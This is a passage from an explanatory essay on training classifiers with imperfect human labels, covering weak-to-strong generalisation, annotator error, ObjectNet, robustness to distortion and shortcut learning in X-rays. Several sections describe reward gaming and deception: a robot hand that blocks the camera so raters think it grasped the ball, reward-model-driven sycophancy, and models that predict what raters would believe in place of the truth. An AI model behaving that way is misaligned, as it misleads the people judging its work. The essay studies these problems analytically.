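The supervisor labels inputs with both signals correctly because of the easy signal. The student can learn from those labels that the hard signal goes with the same answer, and can then classify inputs that have only the hard signal. Cunningham's dog classifier depends on the same step.

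The result depends on the amount of data and the length of training. With 75 examples, the student memorised the labels and was about as accurate as its supervisor. With 2,000, it became more accurate than the supervisor even though it eventually fitted the labels, including the wrong ones. With 20,000, it was almost perfect early in training and gave the correct answer even for examples with wrong labels, but its accuracy fell as training continued.

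Oh and colleagues prove the early correction but explain the later decline only informally. Under the usual penalty, each example pulls on the student in proportion to 1 minus the probability that the student gives to its label. Once the student is 99 per cent sure of the correct answers, each correctly labelled example has a pull of 0.01 and each wrongly labelled one has a pull of 0.99. One wrong label then pulls as hard as 99 correct ones, and the student begins to lose the hard signal.

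They also tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, after darkening the digits 4 to 9 to make them hard to see. The student had to classify the digits as odd or even.

| Training examples | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The gain appears and then shrinks, as the theory suggests. But this is weak support, because each figure is an average of only five runs and the student's accuracy varied by one to four percentage points between runs. The students in these experiments were not pretrained and got their advantage from a suitable design, which shows that pretraining is not the only source of a better prior.

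### Choosing which labels to use

More recent methods try to keep harmful labels out of the student's training. Lang, Huang and Li, for example, train the student to estimate the probability that its own answer is right. If the estimate is above 80 per cent, they use that answer as the training label. Otherwise, they use the weak supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

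They tested this with Qwen-14B, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter language model, on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and questions that need common sense (CosmosQA). The supervisor was either a smaller Qwen model or GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Supervisor and test | Supervisor | Ordinary fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective training | Correct labels |
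|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 |

On BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than GPT-2. The PGR was (62.22 − 64.91) / (89.91 − 64.91), or about −11 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. Selective training did best, at 15 per cent, but still left most of the gap to training on correct labels. With the better supervisor, the confidence loss raised PGR to 33 per cent on the same test. Rewarding a student for confidence in its own predictions can therefore reduce its accuracy when the labels are too poor to guide it towards the right answers.

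Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, assess the supervisor's answers instead of the student's. As the supervisor produces each label, a small network uses the supervisor's internal numbers to estimate how likely the label is to be correct. The student then learns only from the highest-scoring labels. When a small Qwen model supervised on general-knowledge questions, about 98 per cent of the selected labels were correct, although the model answered only 53 per cent of the test questions correctly.

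| Student and subject | Supervisor | Student before fine-tuning | Randomly chosen weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that trusted labels worked almost as well as correct ones. In five of the eight general-knowledge comparisons, there was no significant difference between the two, and in one the trusted labels did better.

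Much of a student's lead over its supervisor can come from pretraining. OLMo2-13B was more than 30 percentage points ahead before it was trained on any of its supervisor's labels. By Burns and colleagues' formula, it would already have had a PGR of 81 per cent at that point. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a stricter measure, the improvement from weak labels as a share of the improvement from correct labels. For this student, that share was 12 per cent with randomly chosen weak labels and 96 per cent with trusted ones.

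Both methods need correct answers from other datasets as well as weak labels. Lang, Huang and Li use those answers to train the student's estimate of its own accuracy, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues use them to train the network that scores the labels. The scoring network also worked on a different set of multiple-choice questions but did worse when the format of the task changed. The equivalent for human labels would be a way to predict from other tasks which of a person's answers to believe.

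### Guessing who wrote a blog post

All the supervisors so far in this section were programs. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) includes a small test with human labels, on a task where a language model is much better than people. The task is to judge which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, is more likely to be the man's. The answer key uses the genders the bloggers reported for themselves, so it doesn't depend on a reader's opinion.

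Five paid annotators answered 100 test questions with 60 per cent accuracy. They also labelled 48 training examples with 53.8 per cent accuracy. The team compared these training labels with correct ones and with labels the model produced for itself.

| Source of the answers or labels | Accuracy on the test questions |
|---|---|
| The annotators themselves | 60% |
| Llama model with GPT-4o's labels | 77.0% |
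| Llama model with its own labels | 79.7% |
| Llama model with correct labels | 80.5% |

The model did worse with the human labels than with its own labels, but Wen and colleagues show this result only as a bar in a chart. They used the human labels as examples in the prompt rather than fine-tuning the model on them. The test therefore supports the claim that poor human labels can fail to bring out an ability the model has. It is less informative about whether fine-tuning on thousands of such labels would produce a classifier better than the annotators.

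The human labels barely indicated which distinction the model was supposed to learn. On average, about 26 of the 48 were correct, when tossing a coin would give 24. A model that sorted the posts by the writers' real gender with 80 per cent accuracy would match about 25 of the labels, and one that sorted them by something unrelated would match 24. In the dog example at the start of this section, 70 per cent of the labels were correct and the right distinction stood out clearly. Here, the model had to rely mostly on the wording of the task.

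Wen and colleagues have the model produce its own labels by searching for a set in which it can predict each label well from all the others. If it gives each of four labels a probability of 90 per cent, the logarithms of those probabilities add up to 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. If it can only guess, giving each label 50 per cent, they add up to 4 × ln 0.5 = −2.77, a worse score. The search also penalises contradictions, such as choosing post A as more likely to be the man's, then choosing post B when the order is reversed. It typically starts from eight random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and mostly keeps the changes that improve the score.

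An obvious objection is that correct labels were already available, because the bloggers had stated their gender. A developer would have had no reason to pay people to guess it, and the correct labels worked slightly better than the model's own. The model had probably also learned how men and women write from text whose authors identified themselves. If so, its advantage comes from recorded facts rather than people's guesses, as it did for the networks that recognised sex from retinal photographs. Wen and colleagues also concede that they cannot check whether Llama's pretraining text included their test data.

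Their other comparisons with human labels give mixed results. On Alpaca, a collection of chatbot replies, a model trained on one person's judgement per example agreed with the majority of four people 65.5 per cent of the time. Training on the model's own labels raised this to 68.0 per cent. The answer key is again a human consensus, so the gain could come from averaging out individual raters' errors.

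Better human labels changed the outcome. Wen and colleagues trained reward models from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Training on 5,000 human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products gave higher average accuracy than training on the model's own labels. The human labels helped most on two difficult tests, where the model trained on them reached 66 per cent accuracy and most of the other models scored close to chance.

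Wen and colleagues also built a task on which a model without labels could not succeed. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to choose the better poem. The model's own labels were consistent with one another but no more accurate than guessing, because nothing in its pretraining could reveal the rule. A handful of labels from someone who knew the rule would have given the model the information it lacked.

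## When does a classifier learn its labellers' mistakes instead?

A classifier learns a mistake when most labellers make it on the same kind of input. Suppose 70 per cent of people call a certain kind of wolf a dog. The majority label on a photograph of this wolf is more likely to be wrong than one person's label, and adding labellers makes an error even more likely. If people instead make independent random errors 30 per cent of the time, adding labellers makes an error less likely by the same amount.

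| People who label each photograph | Chance of a wrong majority if 70% of people share the error | Chance of a wrong majority if errors are random, at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

A classifier trained on such labels can be less accurate than the labels themselves. If this wolf appears in a tenth of the photographs and people label everything else correctly, 7 per cent of the labels are wrong. A classifier that always gives the more common answer is wrong about every wolf, or 10 per cent of the photographs.

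Combining the labels before training also hides the problem. A classifier trained on individual labels would give this wolf a 70 per cent chance of being a dog, which at least shows that people disagree. If the developer first replaces every 25 answers with their majority vote, 98 per cent of the wolf's training labels are "dog", and the classifier's confidence rises to match. Cleaning the data by discarding labels that contradict the classifier would also hide the disagreement, because it would remove the correct labels.

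### The example, the annotator and the occasion

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) adapt a method from survey research to work out where labelling errors come from. They treat each label as a measurement of the correct answer and split its error into three parts:

error = β + ρ + σ.

Here β depends on the example, ρ on the labeller and σ on the occasion. A blurred photograph is hard for everybody, so it affects β. If someone without medical knowledge twice marks a true claim about vitamin D as false, they have a stable weakness, which belongs to ρ. If someone correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects it on another day, the error belongs to σ.

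Voting removes σ errors, and it also removes ρ errors unless one person labels most of the data. Errors of the β kind, such as the one about the wolf, can remain after any number of votes.

For tasks such as judging whether a remark is offensive, Chew and colleagues add a fourth part, which lets the correct answer differ between annotators. They tried the framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained each answer. Two months later, the same annotators judged their own and one another's labels and explanations.

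Chew and colleagues first counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus. The table gives the estimated variation from each source and how much the odds of an error rise when that source is one standard deviation worse than average.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Odds of an error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pair | 0.74 | 2.1 |
| Annotator | 0.30 | 1.35 |
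| Occasion | 0.22 | 1.25 |

The sentence pair accounts for about 80 per cent of the variance from these three sources. The odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs, but that figure is partly circular because the measure of ambiguity came from the annotations themselves.

When Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error only if its own annotator later rejected it, the standard deviation for sentence pairs fell to 0.05 and the one for annotators rose to 1.19. They conclude that much of the disagreement in this dataset reflects people's stable ways of interpreting sentences. But four people are very few for estimating how annotators differ, and Chew and colleagues concede that two people may agree consistently because they share a rule of thumb, which need not be a valid interpretation.

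Neither definition of error can detect a mistake that everyone makes and nobody later notices. If all four annotators give a sentence pair the same wrong label, that label becomes the consensus, and the first calculation records no errors. With the wolf, it would record errors only for the 30 per cent of people who were right.

### Models that recognise their annotators

An annotator's personal habits matter most when a few people produce most of the data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examines three such datasets using BERT, a pretrained language model. For two of them, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, annotators wrote questions with right and wrong answers. For the third, MNLI, they wrote sentences that followed from a given sentence, contradicted it or did neither.

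Geva and colleagues first gave BERT the identity of the annotator who had written each example. This should not have helped if the annotator's identity was irrelevant to the answer.

| Dataset | Annotators | Accuracy without the annotator's identity | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance, but the other two are unlikely to be. BERT could also often identify the most productive annotators from their writing alone. Geva and colleagues measured this by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed cases and false alarms. The scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive annotators in CommonsenseQA, and 0.8 for one person who had written 24 per cent of OpenBookQA. They were below 0.5 for MNLI, which has about 400,000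 examples.

Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on questions written by people whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on the same number of randomly chosen questions, for all five groups of annotators they tried. On the other two datasets, accuracy was lower in about half of the cases.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the new annotators had written harder questions. They took the most productive annotators one at a time and moved 10 to 30 per cent of that person's examples into the training set, keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the person's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the questions were not too hard for BERT, which had needed training examples of that person's writing. In MNLI, accuracy hardly changed.

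These annotators wrote the text as well as the answers, so their habits were visible in the input. Someone who labels photographs leaves no such trace in the picture. But a similar problem could arise if each labeller handled a recognisable batch, for example if one radiologist read every scan from one machine. A classifier could then use the image quality to tell which radiologist labelled a scan and reproduce that radiologist's opinions, which would raise its score on an ordinary test using a random sample of the same data. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people produce the training and test data.

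### An answer that most annotators did not give

The rule for combining labels can itself become what a classifier learns. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, discusses GoEmotions, a dataset from 2020 for which a team from Google, Stanford and Amazon had people tag 58,000 Reddit comments with 28 categories of emotion. One comment was "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Its five annotators chose these tags:

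- excitement and joy
- approval and relief
- admiration
- gratitude
- approval and desire

The team kept any tag that at least two people had chosen, so the consensus label was "approval" even though three of the five had not chosen it.

According to Kucharski, the team's BERT model reached an F1 score of 0.46 at predicting the consensus labels. He compared each annotator with the consensus and found that the model had done better than 87 per cent of them. The comparison can't show whether the model or the annotators understood the comments better, because nobody recorded what the commenters had felt. The model was also scored against labels made by the same rule as its training labels, while the annotators were only giving their own impressions.

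The model also did poorly at first on other emotion datasets, and improved after further training on labels from each one. This would happen if it had learned the conventions of one dataset, although the other datasets may also have contained different kinds of text.

### Reward models and the robot hand

Shared errors can do more damage when developers train a second model to satisfy the first. A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers, and gives each answer a score. The usual formula is

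chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Suppose that, when two answers are equally accurate, people choose the one with an extra paragraph 60 per cent of the time. The reward model then learns to add ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points for that paragraph. Suppose they also choose an accurate answer over an inaccurate one of the same length 65 per cent of the time. Accuracy is then worth ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 points. If the points add up, two extra paragraphs are worth 0.81, so an inaccurate answer scores higher than an accurate one that is two paragraphs shorter.

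The same thing happens if people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The reward model will give extra points for agreement, and a chatbot trained to score highly will learn to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Hiring more raters with the same preference wouldn't remove the bias, because their ratings would only measure that preference more precisely.

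In 2017, Amodei and colleagues asked people to compare videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They trained a reward model on the choices, then trained the robot to score highly on that model. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp on video. More people watching the same video would have made the same mistake, but a second camera might have exposed it.

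The robot's training made a rare mistake common. If people misjudge one video in a hundred, a classifier trained on their judgements might lose a percentage point of accuracy. But a robot trained to get high scores from that classifier can learn to produce the kind of video people misjudge every time.

Some reward-model errors are not human errors. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained a model to write summaries that a reward model would score highly, and varied how far it could move from its original behaviour. As they loosened this limit, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's ratings rose and then fell. Some of the summaries written under the loosest limits contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp". People could see that these summaries were bad, so new ratings could correct the reward model, whereas new ratings of the robot videos would have repeated the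 original mistake.

### Predicting people or reporting the truth

The human simulator in Christiano and colleagues' thought experiment predicts what a person would answer. Wherever people make predictable mistakes, it fits their labels better than a model that reports the truth. If people make 200 predictable mistakes in 10,000 labels, the truthful model matches 9,800 labels and the human simulator matches all 10,000. Random slips don't affect the comparison, because neither model can predict them.

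A classifier can learn the correct answer for some inputs and its labellers' mistakes for others. It could learn to tell dogs from wolves correctly, with a single exception for the wolf that people get wrong. This exception takes little capacity to learn, and it improves the classifier's fit to the label on every mislabelled photograph of that wolf. A classifier therefore probably copies mistakes most readily when they are regular and easy to describe.

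One reply is that predicting people may be harder than reporting the truth. A model that predicts people in general needs to represent how they reason from what they see, while a model that reports the truth only needs to connect their words to things it already represents. A developer could therefore penalise complexity, for instance by stopping training early or keeping the parameters small.

Suppose this penalty for predicting people equals the penalty for contradicting 50 extra labels. Training then favours the truthful model if the labels contain fewer than 50 predictable mistakes. That means an error rate of just under 0.5 per cent in a set of 10,000 labels, but with the same penalty, just under 0.005 per cent in a set of a million. Christiano and colleagues call this allowance for mistakes a margin of error, and expect it to be larger for models that need fewer examples.

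Christiano and colleagues also explain how a penalty on complexity could backfire. If a model represents a room as a vast number of atoms, the rule that translates those atoms into "the diamond is there" may be more complicated than a model of a person looking at a video. The penalty would then favour predicting the person's judgement. Penalising computation time has a similar weakness, although they consider it more promising. A dog classifier may have less trouble with translation, since image networks already represent something fairly close to the difference between dogs and wolves. But a penalty large enough to prevent one simple exception for a wolf might also prevent the classifier from learning about rare breeds.

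Early stopping helps only if the model learns the truth before it learns the labellers' mistakes. Developers also need correct labels to find the right moment to stop, as Burns and colleagues did in their experiments.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another possible remedy, which is to reward models whose answers vary more with their internal state. But a model could predict what a person would consider possible and pick one of those possibilities at random. Its answers would then vary a good deal without being more truthful.

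### Better labels and their limits

Christiano and colleagues are more optimistic about reducing the mistakes in the labels, and suggest several methods. Developers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that it is wrong. They could train an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be mistaken. They could also look for the few examples that most influence the model's behaviour and discard them or relabel them more carefully.

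For the wolf, the first method helps only if the people who call it a dog are unsure. A critic that pointed out the shape of the skull might change their minds. Searching for a few unusual examples would probably fail, because wrong labels don't stand out when they make up 70 per cent of the labels on a common animal.

In practice, Christiano and colleagues would also train several models with different penalties and treat an action as suspect if any model reports a problem. A developer could similarly train several dog classifiers and have an expert check every photograph that at least one classifies as a wolf. This would miss the mistake if all the classifiers had learned it.

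Even perfect labels would not guarantee a truthful model. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about a model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, meaning one that reports what it believes. Their example is a model that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers want it to say whether the sun was shining, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend directly on whether it shone. If all their marks in training are right, a model that gives the answer they would mark as correct gets the same marks as an honest model. The two models may then give different answers when the developers would be wrong.

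The theorem does not show that training usually produces the dishonest model. And it covers only strategies that consider behaviour alone, so it does not rule out methods that also consider a model's internal workings.

### A proof about fine-tuning on weak labels

*A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on what a strong model can gain from fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers, and concludes that the strong model will learn to copy the weaker one's mistakes. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which classifiers learned well from very noisy labels, but the proof's assumptions explain most of the difference.

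The strong model starts with two ways of answering, such as its ordinary style and the style of a pirate, and the developer wants the pirate. The weak model always uses the right style but adds random errors to the content. The theorem represents answers as numbers and measures error by squared distance. It states that the average error after fine-tuning is at least

α²(τ² + σ²) + (1 − α)² × the average of r²δ².

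Here τ² is the normal variance among good answers, σ² is the variance of the weak model's errors, and δ is the distance between the answers in the two styles. The number α runs from 0, where the strong model ignores the weak labels, to 1, where it follows them completely. The remaining term is

r = w₂ / (w₁e^E + w₂), with E = αδ²/(2τ²) + (α/τ²)²δ²(τ² + σ²),

where w₁ and w₂ are the strong model's initial probabilities of using the right and the wrong style.

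Take invented values of τ² = 0.01, σ² = 100 and δ² = 1, and let both styles be equally likely at first.

| α | Minimum error according to the theorem |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| 1 | about 100 |

The model uses the wrong style half the time at α = 0, while at α = 1 it uses the right style but reproduces all of the weak model's errors. The theorem's lower bound on the error is much smaller at α = 0.01, so the theorem does not rule out a good compromise there, but the actual error could be far higher than the bound.

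Two assumptions limit what the proof implies about human labels. First, the set of prompts is fixed, and the fine-tuned answer to each prompt depends only on the strong model's original answer and the weak label for that prompt. This rules out the averaging across similar examples that made the noisy digits learnable. Second, the errors are random, with no tendency in any direction. The theorem therefore describes a model that memorises random errors, and does not cover shared errors like the one about the wolf.

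Somerstep and colleagues propose having the strong model correct the labels before training on them. They put many examples labelled by the weak model in its prompt, have it answer each training question again, and fine-tune it on the new answers. In one example, the weak model, Falcon-7B, replied in pirate style that John Wayne had played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5 copied the style from the examples but correctly named Paul Newman. Under the theorem's assumptions, the probability that the strong model assigns to the right style approaches 1 as the number of examples grows, provided that the two styles give sufficiently different answers.

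This works because the strong model has no way of answering that includes the weak model's mistakes. A model pretrained on human writing may have a way of answering that includes people's mistakes. If its two options were to answer correctly or to answer as most people would, and the examples in its prompt contained errors that people share, the same calculation would give increasing probability to answering as most people would.

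## Do the cues still work on data unlike the training data?

Cues that a classifier learns from human labels often fail on new kinds of data. For years, image networks lost far more accuracy than people when photographs were unusual or unclear. By 2021, a few networks had overtaken people on many kinds of distorted picture, at least when people saw each one for only a fifth of a second. They had not overtaken people on blurred pictures, the kind in Cunningham's example.

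Researchers have run close versions of both tests Cunningham proposed, first with new photographs of known objects and then with degraded copies of clear photographs.

### New photographs of familiar objects

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built the *ObjectNet* test set of 50,000 pictures by paying people to photograph household objects at home. Workers read a short description of an object on their phones, with no picture, and the name of a room. An animated box on the screen then showed them how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The software chose at random among four rooms, three viewpoints and fifty rotations, so the pictures can include a chair lying on its back in a bathroom.

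The worker knew what the object was before photographing it, so the label did not depend on anyone recognising it afterwards. Barbu and colleagues still checked every picture and rejected about 48 per cent of the 95,824 they received. The most common reasons were that the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object, or that many workers shared one workplace and its backgrounds. They told the checkers to reject a picture only if it clearly broke the rules, because a stricter check would have favoured objects that people find easy to recognise.

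Six networks from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, were then tested on the 113 kinds of object in the test set that ImageNet also covers. Their accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own pictures of those objects. ResNet-152, for example, was right about 29 per cent of the time. In a preliminary check, seven people were right about 95 per cent of the time, although they had the slightly different task of saying what objects were in the scene.

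The networks had depended on objects appearing in their usual places and positions. Their accuracy differed by about 15 percentage points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. On pictures taken in the most favourable conditions, their accuracy returned most of the way to its level on ImageNet.

More labels helped less than one might expect. Barbu and colleagues retrained ResNet-152's last layer, which combines the features that the rest of the network computes, on some of the new pictures.

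| New labelled pictures per kind of object | Accuracy on ObjectNet |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 8 | 39% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 64 | 50% |

Eight pictures per class raised accuracy by ten points here, compared with an average of about 37 points on eleven other collections. The network probably lacked features that stay the same when an object turns over, and a new last layer can't create them.

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) suggests another reason for the drop. The networks had been trained on pictures of individual objects, whereas ObjectNet's pictures show whole scenes, so the clutter may cause some of the errors. The paper therefore tests networks on objects cut out of their surroundings. That would make the test fairer to the networks, but people could recognize the objects despite the clutter.

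Later models have recovered much of the lost accuracy. Google's CoCa, from 2022, scored about 83 per cent on ObjectNet. But it learned from billions of pictures, many of them with text from the web, so its score does not show what can be learned from labellers' judgements alone. Like Barbu's workers, somebody who posts a photograph of their own kettle knows what it is without having to judge from the picture.

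The pictures most relevant to Cunningham's claim are the roughly 5 per cent that people got wrong. Barbu and colleagues report that the pictures people consistently mislabelled mostly showed unusual examples of an object or viewpoints that hid its shape. A model could reach 83 per cent accuracy without getting any of these right.

### Twelve ways to spoil a picture

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues ran a version of the second test in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). They distorted ImageNet pictures in twelve ways and compared three networks with people, who gave 82,880 answers in a laboratory. Both the people and the networks chose among 16 categories, such as dog, chair and aeroplane. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds before a patch of noise replaced it. The short display limits feedback between brain areas, a process these networks have no equivalent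 of.

| Distortion | Result |
|---|---|
| Colour removed, or replaced by the opposite colour | people and networks about equal |
| Low contrast; two ways of disturbing the wave patterns that make up an image | people slightly ahead |
| Random pixel noise, blur, loss of everything except fine detail, rotation, three kinds of warping | people well ahead |

As the pictures got worse, the networks also gave the same few answers more and more often. ResNet-152 classified almost every picture as a bottle when the pixel noise was strong.

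Geirhos and colleagues next trained new networks on distorted pictures. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information to recognise the object. But the gain hardly carried over to other distortions. A network trained on every distortion except one kind of pixel noise was right only 11 to 14 per cent of the time on that noise, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing and over 70 per cent for a network trained on that noise. Training on one kind of noise did not help even with another kind that looks much the same to people.

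These specialised networks were superhuman, but they do not support Cunningham's claim. Their labels came from people who had seen the clear originals, as did the labels for the blurred training copies discussed earlier.

### Models that overtook people

Three years later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The people again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, and they gave 85,120 answers in total. Models were now ahead on 12 of the sets. People still led on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

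| Model | What it learned from | Average accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million ImageNet pictures with human labels | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | the same | 55.9% |
| CLIP | 400 million web pictures with text | 70.8% |
| ViT-L, larger training set | 14 million ImageNet pictures with human labels | 73.3% |
| Noisy Student | human labels, then 300 million pictures labelled by a network | 82.9% |

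ViT-L is the most important of these networks for this question because people supplied or confirmed all its labels. It learned from ordinary photographs and still beat the human average on altered ones.

Noisy Student beat people by a large margin. To make it, researchers first trained a network on ImageNet's human labels and had it label 300 million other pictures. They then trained a second network to give disturbed versions of those pictures the labels that the first had given the undisturbed ones. All the labels therefore derive from human ones, but training on disturbed pictures resembles the 2018 training on distorted copies, so Noisy Student is weaker evidence for Cunningham than ViT-L is.

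Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more than a fifth of a second to look at each picture, and the people who labelled ImageNet had no such limit. Some models beat people who get a single glance, but they may not beat someone who studies the same picture for a minute.

Adding training pictures improved robustness more than any other change Geirhos and colleagues examined. They also tested whether CLIP did well simply because its labels were better than ImageNet's. They used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on the new labels. This model was no more robust to distortion than one trained on the original labels.

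Training networks on pictures without labels made little difference either. One such method, SimCLR, produced networks that handled noise, low contrast and loss of coarse detail unusually well. But networks trained on human labels did just as well when their training pictures were randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred in the same way. SimCLR's advantage therefore came from those alterations, which made the training set more varied.

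### Were the models right where people were wrong?

A model can beat people on average and still miss the pictures that people miss. Geirhos and colleagues therefore measured error consistency, which shows how far two sets of answers go wrong on the same pictures beyond what chance would produce:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here "agreement" means that both observers are right or both are wrong. If two observers are each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of pictures. If they actually agree on 95.25 per cent, their error consistency is (0.9525 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.5.

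On the five sets where people outperformed the models, the more accurate a model was, the more its errors resembled people's. This pattern did not hold on the 12 sets where models outperformed people. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, had an error consistency with people of only 0.17 across the 17 sets, compared with 0.28 for CLIP.

The published averages suggest that Noisy Student correctly classified roughly six in ten of the pictures a typical observer missed. The two were both right or both wrong on 76.4 per cent of pictures, so exactly one of them was right on the other 23.6 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues give the human average only on a chart, but it must be below ViT-L's 73.3 per cent. If it was 72 per cent, Noisy Student led by 10.9 points. Noisy Student alone was then right on (23.6 + 10.9)/2 = 17.3 per cent of pictures, and the observer alone on 6.3 per cent. The observer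 missed 28 per cent, and 17.3 is about six-tenths of 28. Assuming a human average of 65 per cent gives nearly the same proportion.

That is a large share, but many of those mistakes may have been random. Someone who blinks during a 200-millisecond display will miss a picture that other people recognise, and a vote among several observers would correct the error without any new cue. The estimate compares the model with one person at a time, so it can't separate these lapses from mistakes that everyone makes.

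People share many of their errors on distorted pictures. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the 2021 answers after putting all the distortions on one scale of human difficulty. They converted each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)), subtracted the average for unaltered pictures, and divided the result by the usual spread on those pictures. For example, if accuracy falls from 95 per cent on unaltered pictures to 70 per cent on distorted ones, the converted value falls from 2.94 to 0.85. With a spread of 0.5, the difficulty score is about −4.2.

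The 65 combinations of distortion and strength fell into groups on this scale, from nearly normal pictures to ones so damaged that people could only guess. Models were usually more accurate than people on the nearly normal pictures, but people were often more accurate under heavy blur. Between those extremes, people's errors were more similar to each other than any model's errors were to people's.

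A classifier with different cues would have the most to gain on these shared errors. But low error consistency isn't enough to show a gain, because a model can also differ from people by missing pictures they recognise. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on more pictures often made models' errors more like people's, most clearly on the five sets where people did better. The amount of data is not the only influence, however. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces a later version of the benchmark's leaderboard. On it, one version of ViT-22B, a model trained on 4 billion pictures, has the same error consistency as CLIP, which was trained on a tenth as many.

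### Hospital marks on chest X-rays

An unfamiliar cue can also be a shortcut, and the best-known cases come from chest X-rays. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai, a hospital in New York, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), using labels taken from radiologists' reports. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the NIH ones.

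A network trained on X-rays from two institutions had an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same institutions (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Its AUC was 0.82 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

A network could identify whether an X-ray came from Mount Sinai or the NIH more than 99.9 per cent of the time. One visible difference was the metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image to distinguish left from right. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without examining the lungs, would give an AUC of 0.86 on the combined set, but would be no better than guessing within either institution.

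In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee described a similar problem in networks that detect COVID-19 from X-rays. Developers had often taken X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on new images from those collections but much less accurate on images from other hospitals. Text markers and image borders, as well as the lungs, had influenced their answers.

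An ordinary test doesn't show whether the cues still work elsewhere, because the test images usually come from the same places as the training images. In the pneumonia study, accuracy on the training institutions' X-rays would have made the network look ready for use in Indiana.

### Does the cue come from the thing or from the collection?

A good way to judge an unfamiliar cue is by whether it comes from the thing being classified or from how someone collected the data. If it comes from the thing itself, it should still be there when that thing appears in other data.

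Pneumonia fills part of the lung with fluid, which blocks more of the X-rays than air does and leaves a pale patch on the image. The patch appears whether the patient is X-rayed in New York or Indiana, and it is gone from an X-ray taken at Mount Sinai after the patient recovers. Because the patch depends on the disease and not on where the X-ray is taken, it is a reasonable cue in either place, although other conditions can also cause pale patches.

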